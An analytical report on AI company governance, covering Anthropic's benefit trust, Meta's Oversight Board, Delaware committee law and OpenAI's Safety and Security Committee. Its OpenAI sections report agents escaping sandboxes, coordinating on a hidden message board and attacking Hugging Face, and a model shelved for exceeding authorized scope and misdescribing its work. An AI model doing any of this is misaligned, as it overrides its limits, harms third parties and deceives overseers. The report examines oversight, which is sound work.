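Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors give weight to the public's interests. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the value of this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said Twitter's directors would have had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. But in a public benefit corporation, as in any other, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic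 therefore created what it calls a different kind of stockholder.

This stockholder is a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. It holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and carries no vote on most stockholder business. The share lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trustees were to fill one of five board seats at first and eventually three. They are now entitled to fill four of seven.

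Anthropic's trustees have no vote on whether to release a model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. If they thought a launch was reckless, they would have to persuade their directors to stop it, or replace them with directors who would, and the launch could happen before they succeeded. Anthropic doesn't expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions. It says the trustees can, for example, make sure the company's leaders have good reason to test for catastrophic risks, which is a slower kind of influence. The trust therefore takes the choice of who governs Anthropic out of the ordinary channels, but leaves release decisions in them.

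The trustees also have a right to notice of some major changes. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that the company had to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of shares with half or more of the voting power. That is enough time to object, though it may be too little to recruit a new director.

### How many seats does the trust control?

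In 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of its board. In May another trust-appointed director, Jay Kreps, resigned. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026). The trust had filled three seats, other stockholders had filled three, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust had therefore been without the majority it was entitled to for more than four months.

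Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company's public benefit trust has four of the seven board seats and that the founders effectively control the other three. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of its four directors by itself, but the board's nominating committee must consent before the fourth can be appointed or removed. The founders will probably control that committee. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, which allows for this exception.

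Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors on its nominating committee, but it exempts a company whose board somebody controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee. The trust's majority therefore helped to seat a founder on a committee that can deny the trust a fourth director.

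Three directors are still a strong minority, and they can hold other posts. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, whom loops also counts as a trust appointee, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But the trustees might need the seventh director's vote to stop a launch that all the founders supported.

### The trustees, and who can overrule them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees. A trustee who annoys management needs only the support of the other trustees to be renewed. Such short terms would be a weakness if management decided on renewals.

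Three people joined the trust in 2026: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, in January (Anthropic, 2026); Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July (Anthropic, 2026); and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October (Kahn, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of the new members, but it's a serious criticism only if the trustees have to judge models themselves. If their job is to choose directors, a former central banker may be quite good at it.

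Anthropic's trustees don't have the final say over whether their trust continues. In the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic included this provision so that it could correct the experiment if it went wrong. Under the 2026 arrangement, according to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

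The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder business, and a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Employees other than the founders will hold a separate class of share, with votes on a few special matters. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom NPR interviewed, says the founders would need an alliance with the employees to neutralize the trustees, and thezvi reads the prospectus the same way. This suggests that the Class F share does not count toward the majority needed to dissolve the trust, since the second condition would otherwise add nothing to the first.

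Tallarita's example is the same dispute as Larch's, over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. The override rule protects the trust well against outside investors, and against a chief executive acting alone, since one dissenting founder can block an override. It protects the trust much less when the founders agree and the staff want the launch. NPR reports that employees hold an estimated $232 billion in combined equity, so many of them would have a reason to want the launch.

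Dissolving the trust during a safety dispute would also embarrass a company that presents itself as unusually careful, which may deter the founders more than the vote count does. But the trustees also know about the override and might appoint milder directors to avoid provoking its use, which outsiders would never see.

### What outsiders cannot check

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written well before the share sale, raised the possibility that the trustees had no real power and that this would be obvious to anyone who read the trust agreement. The charter by itself gives some reassurance, because both the earlier version and the September 2026 version prevent anyone from converting the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any way around the trustees must therefore be in the trust agreement.

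On 7 October, that agreement and a related voting agreement were still unpublished, and loops thought the voting agreement might even require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. The prospectus has since made the override and the founders' votes much clearer, which answers part of the complaint. The trust still does not have to make its own public filings, so outsiders may not learn whether the trustees ever objected to a launch, or what happened if they did.

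The balance will shift again if the founders leave. The Class F share will eventually lapse, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. According to The Standard, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Under section 141(k), stockholders can remove directors from a staggered board only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If Anthropic's charter makes no exception for Class T directors, the trustees may have to wait until a director's term ends to replace one who disappoints them.

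### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board without changing its own board of directors. An irrevocable trust funds the Oversight Board. Meta set up the trust with $130 million and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to add more when the money runs low, so the Oversight Board's independence is most secure in the first years after each payment.

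Meta has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual cases unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also respond to the Board's recommendations, even those it rejects. In 2021 the Board upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump but rejected its indefinite length. The Board returned the decision to Meta's management and gave them six months to choose a proper penalty. They chose a two-year suspension.

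The Board reports that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a substantial record for a body that a company created to restrain itself. But the percentage is hard to interpret, because a clearer notice to users counts the same as a major policy change, partial adoption can mean very little, and a board that wants a high adoption rate can recommend what it expects the company to accept. The percentage also excludes changes Meta made without asking the Board. In January 2025, for example, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticized it for acting hastily.

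A ruling on a model release is harder to obey than the rulings in these cases. Meta can restore a post within minutes at almost no cost, while stopping Larch 4 for two months could cost Larch a large part of its yearly revenue. A wrong ruling on a post usually harms a few people and Meta can often correct it, but nobody can recall published model weights. Board members can also read a disputed post and compare it with Meta's published rules, but a panel that wants to know what Larch 4 can do needs access to the model and people who can test it.

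Meta's example shows that a company will obey outsiders on many small decisions, but it is weak evidence of what a company would do if a single decision threatened its position against a rival.

### Google, Axon and the Microsoft–OpenAI board

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and planned four meetings for that year. Employees immediately objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition, and another member resigned from the council. Google abolished the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it. The council had no decision-making power. More importantly, Google had no appointment process it could cite to justify its choice of members, and the council had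 no protection from Google.

The ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, began work in 2018. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

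The Axon board had expertise, a clear question and a recorded vote, but no power to veto the company's plans. It also had no right to be heard again before Axon announced a much larger version of a plan the board had just rejected. Axon's pause after the resignations suggests that members had some power through resigning, which they could use only once.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve the release of their most capable models, a power close to a veto. In June 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run a small test before the board's review. The board gave its approval afterwards.

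This failure should worry Larch most, because a stronger remit would not have prevented it. The safety board could review only the releases it was sent. It apparently had no technical means of blocking deployment and no reliable way to notice a test that had already begun. If Larch's panel must approve every release above a certain score, it also needs to see the scores, and Larch's engineers need an instruction not to deploy anything without the panel's written consent.

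### How Delaware judges test a committee

Delaware courts have long dealt with a similar problem in lawsuits that a stockholder brings against a company's directors on the company's behalf. The board sometimes sets up a committee of other directors, which then asks the court to dismiss the case. The committee has legal power to do this under section 141(c), but its members are judging their own colleagues.

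In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a stockholder sued directors of the Zapata Corporation for bringing forward the date of a stock option plan to save insiders tax. The board later appointed two new directors and made them the only members of an investigating committee, which concluded that the lawsuit should end. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that such a committee could seek dismissal but refused to give it the usual deference, because its members might feel a "there but for the grace of God go I" sympathy for the directors they were judging.

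The court set out a two-step test. First, the company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. If the company fails to prove any of these, the lawsuit continues. If it succeeds, the judge may still apply their own business judgment, taking account of law and public policy, and refuse to dismiss the case. The second step deals with committees that meet the formal requirements but reach a result that still looks wrong.

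The *Oracle* ruling of 2003 shows how demanding the first step can be. Stockholders of the software company Oracle had accused four directors, including chief executive Larry Ellison, of insider trading. Oracle's committee consisted of two Stanford professors who had joined the board after the trades and did not depend on the company for a living. They interviewed 70 witnesses, wrote a report of more than 1,100 pages and recommended dismissing the suit.

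But one of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members. Another was a Stanford graduate and a large donor to the university. Ellison had given Stanford millions and was considering giving much more. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine held that Oracle had failed to prove the professors' independence, because people care about friendships, colleagues and institutions as well as money. He did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith. The accused directors later won the case on its merits, so the committee may well have been right, even though it wasn't the right body to decide.

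The outcome in that case depended largely on who had the burden of proof. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the stockholder had to show that directors were not independent, and the Delaware Supreme Court found that ordinary friendships with Martha Stewart were not enough.

### The same test for an AI safety committee

*Zapata* is a useful analogy because a safety committee, like the committee in that case, asks outsiders to accept the word of people the company chose. It is only an analogy, since no Delaware court applies *Zapata* to a decision about releasing a model. Such decisions normally fall under the business judgment rule.

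To establish independence, Larch would have to show that its panel members had no stake in the launch, financial or otherwise. The AI safety field is small, so a panel member may have trained one of Larch's executives, or may run an institute that hopes for the company's grants or early access to its models. Anthropic's trustees would easily pass a financial test because they hold no equity, but a judge following *Oracle* would also ask about their friendships, former jobs and donors. A strict inquiry could exclude nearly everyone who understands the models, so Larch might do better to mix specialists with members from outside the field than to search for five experts without connections.

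A reasonable investigation would require the panel to gather its own evidence rather than rely only on management's slides. The Oracle committee had its own lawyers and questioned witnesses itself. Larch's panel would need a comparable right to order tests, question the safety team without managers in the room, and hire its own specialists. It would also need enough time to do this work. Even an honest panel would fail this part of the test if it received the results on Thursday for a Monday launch.

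The final step is the hardest to copy. Judges can form an independent view about ending a lawsuit because lawsuits are their ordinary work, but few could form one about Larch 4. A regulator with technical staff could perhaps take that role. Without such a regulator, the test loses its safeguard against a careful process that reaches a bad result.

The analogy also fits a safety panel that clears a model for release better than one that stops a launch. The committee in *Zapata* wanted to end outside scrutiny of the company, and the court was suspicious for that reason. A panel's approval may similarly reduce scrutiny by reassuring directors, regulators and customers who would otherwise have asked more questions. Outsiders have much less reason to suspect a panel that stops a launch at the expense of the company that pays it.

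## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its powers and its record

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted him to be candid. The board had the legal authority to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within a week. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chair, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) recounts.

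The directors could dismiss Sam Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors keep funding OpenAI. Investors remained wary of the nonprofit afterwards. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes a May 2025 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the company's structure. That same month, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control altogether, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware could still block its restructuring.

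Holding back one release affects employees and investors much less than losing the chief executive does, so a committee with that narrower power may find it easier to use. A long halt to an important model could still provoke the same threats.

### From advice to a veto

The Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its members were four directors, including Taylor as chair and Altman, and five senior technical staff. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on his own company's conduct, and people who worked for him held most of the other seats.

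In September 2024, OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an oversight committee of the board, and Altman was no longer a member. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024) lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the founder of Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. D'Angelo had sat on the board that dismissed Altman.

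Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that the committee's powers had also grown. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was saying that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, an open-ended power that comes close to a veto.

The directors granted these powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, a resolution that directors sign instead of voting at a meeting. They could have repealed it in the same way.

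### The memorandum with California's attorney general

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, now called OpenAI Group PBC, in which investors would hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. Because the Foundation is a charity with assets in California, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises it and could have objected. He agreed not to object in return for the commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained almost the same commitments.

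The committee's authority now rests on a memorandum as well as a resolution that its own board can repeal. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears disputes about it.

Under clause 8, the PBC's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. The rule also covers the committee's decisions, and is much stricter than the usual requirement that directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit and purpose. Delaware law most clearly allows such a rule when it is in the charter.

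Clause 8 rules out money as a reason for a launch but allows other reasons. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a future in which many people have access to powerful AI is safer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agrees with them could vote for an early release on the basis of the mission alone. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it decides which questions count as safety and security. If directors treat a launch date as a commercial matter, they can again weigh money against other considerations.

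Clause 9 makes the SSC a committee of the Foundation, not of the PBC. A committee of one corporation's board has no automatic power over another corporation, so the Foundation and the PBC agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC what amounts to a veto, "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice.

OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general the contract and any material amendment, but it doesn't need his approval. The two boards that could amend the contract have nearly the same members. The word "effective" also leaves some doubt about whether the PBC must wait for the committee's approval or may go ahead unless the committee objects. The difference would matter if management never brought a model to the committee, which is roughly how Microsoft bypassed its joint safety board with OpenAI.

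Clause 10 names Kolter as the committee's first chair and bars the chair from the PBC's board, though the other members may sit on both boards. Kolter may observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on AI safety. This is generous access for someone without a vote there, but it can't help him with a problem that management has not noticed or has not reported to the directors.

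Clause 11 lets the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Unlike Larch's panel, the SSC can therefore stop the release of a worrying model that scores just below a threshold. Its power over models in training or testing is less clear, because the clause refers to releases. However, the 2024 consent covers "model development and deployment", and the safeguards the committee may require could presumably include halting a test.

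The Foundation must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Clause 11 sets no notice period, whereas clause 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. Notice gives Bonta time to object or go to court, but no power to veto the change.

In an Associated Press interview that appears in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. That seems right about what the committee is allowed to do, but its powers are now considerably harder to take away.

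### How a model reaches the committee

The committee becomes involved late, after the Safety Advisory Group has made its recommendations and company leadership has briefed the members. It can ask for more data before its final review, but its members have to know what to ask for.

The written rules for the earlier steps became less clear in 2026. The Preparedness Framework covers models that only OpenAI's own staff use, commits the company to outside testing, and requires it to stop developing any model that reaches a critical level in certain dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 OpenAI also published the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, calls the newer document a watered-down version. It applies mainly to models that outsiders use, and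 on outside evaluation it provides only that OpenAI may seek input.

The committee can demand more than either framework requires, but holding a company to a written promise is easier than asking it for something new in the week before a launch.

Outsiders can't read most of the documents that define the committee's job. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the 2024 consent, the contract containing the approval right, or the Support and Services Agreement, under which the PBC supplies the Foundation with staff and technology. Kolter treats the committee's proceedings as confidential.

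### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He testified about this on 12 May 2026 at the trial in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that the nonprofit was trying to abandon its charitable purpose. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions it had ended up delaying a model by asking questions or requesting more data. He also said there had been no pushback.

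This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, even though it comes from the committee's own chair. Not For Private Gain called it encouraging but complained that the public still lacks details of when and why the committee acted. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the two delays lasted days or months, whether they came before or after the memorandum, or whether the committee had spotted something that management missed. The lack of pushback could equally mean that management respects the committee or that the committee has asked only for delays that caused the company little trouble.

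The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. If managers expect an awkward question about missing data, they have a reason to collect the data beforehand, and a count of vetoes would not include that effect.

Even this much became public only because a private lawsuit went to trial and Kolter testified under oath about the committee's record. A reporter could ask him about it but could not compel him to answer.

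### Inside OpenAI, May to August 2026

OpenAI's researchers later reported that AI agents inside the company began communicating on an improvised message board on 12 May, the day Kolter testified. OpenAI was training and testing the agents in sandboxes, environments that should have isolated them from one another and from the internet. Two months later, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The table follows an account that Not For Private Gain compiled from OpenAI's publications and press reports.

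| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents working on separate tasks used a shared message board | A team noticed but did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation | They advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff repaired it and erased the message board as a side effect |
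| 7 July | The repair was complete | The company resumed its cyber evaluations |
| Mid-July | About 700 agents took part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the attack | It gave the SSC oversight of its investigation |
| 18 August | OpenAI had concluded that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities | It kept many workloads paused and promised new safeguards |
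| 28 August | The largest training run was still on hold | OpenAI restarted it |

On 27 June and again on 7 July, people at OpenAI could have kept the evaluation stopped but let it run. OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these evaluations. Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable, and cites an employee who admitted that related incidents had been happening for a while. Some of this is clearer in hindsight, and a responder in June may have seen only one more oddity among many. The July restart is harder to excuse because the agents had already brought down a server.

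Both decisions concerned the safety of model development, so they fall within the committee's written authority. Very little is public about its role in them. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had played any role before the attack, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier sandbox failures.

If the committee knew about the June warning and let the evaluation continue, it shares the misjudgment, and OpenAI may need different members. If nobody told the committee, its members may not be the problem, and OpenAI needs a rule about what staff must report to them and how fast. Kolter's right to see what the PBC's directors see would not have helped if the directors had not been told about the warning either.

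What the committee knew may become an issue in the investigation. Its members would then be in a position similar to that of the committee in *Zapata*, judging people they worked with and perhaps themselves. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but their published investigation concerned the agents' behavior.

The chair had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 11 September. TechCrunch asked OpenAI for his view of the company's approach to safety since the incidents and got no reply, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of its article. The same article says the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, which OpenAI had begun to deploy the week before. If so, the committee presumably cleared Astra while still overseeing the investigation.

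### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the scope of what users had authorized and on how it described its work to them (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

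None of these accounts names the person or body that made the decision. CBS News and Rai attribute it to OpenAI and don't mention the committee. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a "seemingly unilateral decision" by the company.

Under OpenAI's usual process, Altman or his delegate would have made the decision. The committee might have asked for the halt, agreed to one that management had already chosen, or never had to consider the model. If management acted alone, the ordinary channel worked, and the case is no evidence for the committee's veto unless management held the model back because it expected the committee to refuse.

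The model's reported faults were poor honesty and a tendency to exceed instructions, whereas OpenAI's thresholds measure capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks or biological research. Clause 11 would be useful in this sort of case, because the committee could have stopped the release even if the model had passed every threshold.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks no private company should make it. His objection would also apply if the committee had decided, since its members are directors of OpenAI's parent.

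### The critics' case and OpenAI's answers

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain called the approval right over safety decisions the most important change from OpenAI's original proposal, which would have left the nonprofit to do philanthropy. But it complained that the people who hold the right may not be able to use it well.

All the committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, for grantmaking and general operations, and was still looking for an executive director. It planned to spend at least $1 billion over the year, so twenty specialists for the committee, even at $1 million each, would have cost at most 2% of its planned spending.

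The closest OpenAI came to an answer was Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", and the nonprofit is a grantmaking organization. The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the Foundation as an overseer.

Clause 13 of the memorandum offers a better defense than Taylor's. It entitles the Foundation to use the PBC's staff, models and research without charge where it reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore get a good deal of technical help without employing its own staff. But the people helping it would still have careers at the PBC and managers there who wanted the launch.

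OpenAI has done more to give the committee expertise. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

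A company that wanted a docile committee would be unlikely to choose him. A judge following the *Oracle* ruling might still ask about his four years at OpenAI. He also has another job, so his appointment does little to ease the shortage of time.

The critics' second complaint is that the two boards have almost the same members. In July 2026, all ten of the Foundation's directors except Kolter were also directors of the PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and to help the mission and commercial success advance together. A separate board that knew little about the business might depend even more on what management chose to tell it. But under the present arrangement, a director can hear the commercial case for a launch at a PBC meeting and then have to disregard it when voting on the committee. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even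 conscientious directors could do this consistently. The memorandum requires directors to take annual training on their duties, which the PBC's chief compliance officer helps to provide.

Some directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. The coalition counts six of the ten with ties to the company or its market. Two of them, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 and run companies that buy OpenAI's products. D'Angelo's company Quora is also a major customer. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Vélez and Vince, it stressed their experience leading global institutions. That experience may qualify them well for a company's board, but it has little to do with deciding whether a model is safe.

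When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition worries that these holdings could bias the committee toward speed. OpenAI says the arrangement links the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value.

The warrant is a bigger concern than the 26% stake. It pays nothing whether the share price rises ninefold or collapses, so it rewards very large gains without penalizing large losses. The stake would lose value in a collapse, which gives the Foundation a reason to fear a disaster. The money would also go to a charity, so the committee's members have less at stake than Larch's chief executive has in her bonus.

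The PBC's shareholders can also remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any 12 months. They can't remove Kolter or Christiano this way, because neither sits on the PBC's board.

### The commitments due after a year

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, so the commitments with a one-year limit fell due in late October 2026.

Clause 14 required at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano serves only on that board, since he is a non-voting observer at the PBC, but he was not a director when the parties signed. If "current" means in office in October 2025, one of the existing directors had to give up a seat on the PBC's board. In its own account of its structure, OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the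 Foundation's board, which supports this reading. If "current" means in office at the deadline, Christiano's appointment is enough. The Foundation's announcement links him to the 2025 commitments in general terms but does not claim that he satisfies clause 14.

The looser reading helps by giving the committee a member with no duties to the PBC. The stricter reading would also have freed an existing director from divided loyalties. Christiano joined the board but no one left, so nine of its eleven directors still had duties to the PBC as well.

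Clause 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, when the coalition asked the company to use the first report to explain how the committee had used its powers and what staff had told it about the incidents. The clause doesn't mention the committee, so OpenAI could comply without answering any of the questions about June and July.

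In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a critical level of capability. By early September the framework was 17 months old. OpenAI had already designated Astra as critical in cyber capability, but the revision it had promised on 18 August had not yet appeared. The framework therefore contained no safeguards for a model at that level against which the committee could have checked OpenAI's plans.

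### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. When Bonta filed, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

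Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

In comments to the Associated Press for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state's suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

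Bonta is suing under laws that apply to any business, and neither claim, as the press describes them, is for breach of the memorandum. He could therefore have sued in much the same way if the committee had never existed. The memorandum gave his office quarterly meetings with senior PBC staff and a right to timely information. He still needed an investigative subpoena, which the Los Angeles Times dates to September, and his office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

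The OpenAI Foundation, the committee's parent, is being sued alongside the PBC over conduct that the committee was meant to oversee. If the case goes forward, each side will have to hand over relevant documents, some of which may show what the committee knew in June.

The committee could have acted faster than the court. It could in principle have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, while Bonta filed four months after the attack. But a judge doesn't depend on OpenAI's management for information the way the committee does, and OpenAI's directors can't change the court's powers.

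Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. He also wants an order that OpenAI develop and test its models safely, which could matter far more. To write a useful order, a judge would have to decide what safe testing of an unreleased model requires, and the committee could then no longer approve anything less.

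## What a government may hand to a commissioned body

Rob Bonta can ask a San Francisco judge to control how OpenAI tests its models because California already has laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A government that wants a special body to give similar orders also needs a law. Without one, it can ask almost anyone for advice but can't make a company follow it.

Suppose the federal government, rather than Larch, sets up the panel of five outsiders to decide whether Larch 4 may go on sale in March.

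### Statutes and executive orders

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he couldn't, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. The same reasoning would apply if a president created Larch's panel by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. The order could direct officials to consult the panel but could not by itself require Larch to wait.

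Congress could require Larch to wait. For example, nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created in 1974. Congress would have to give an AI panel an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for failing it, both in 1935. An instruction to block models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would very probably be enough.

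An executive order can do a lot with powers that Congress has already granted. In a 2023 order on AI, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to have the Commerce Department make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Without such powers, a body that a president creates has to rely on cooperation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began with an executive order, could not compel companies to give evidence.

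Executive orders are also easy to cancel, so a panel that depends on one can disappear between launches. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

### Who may hold the power

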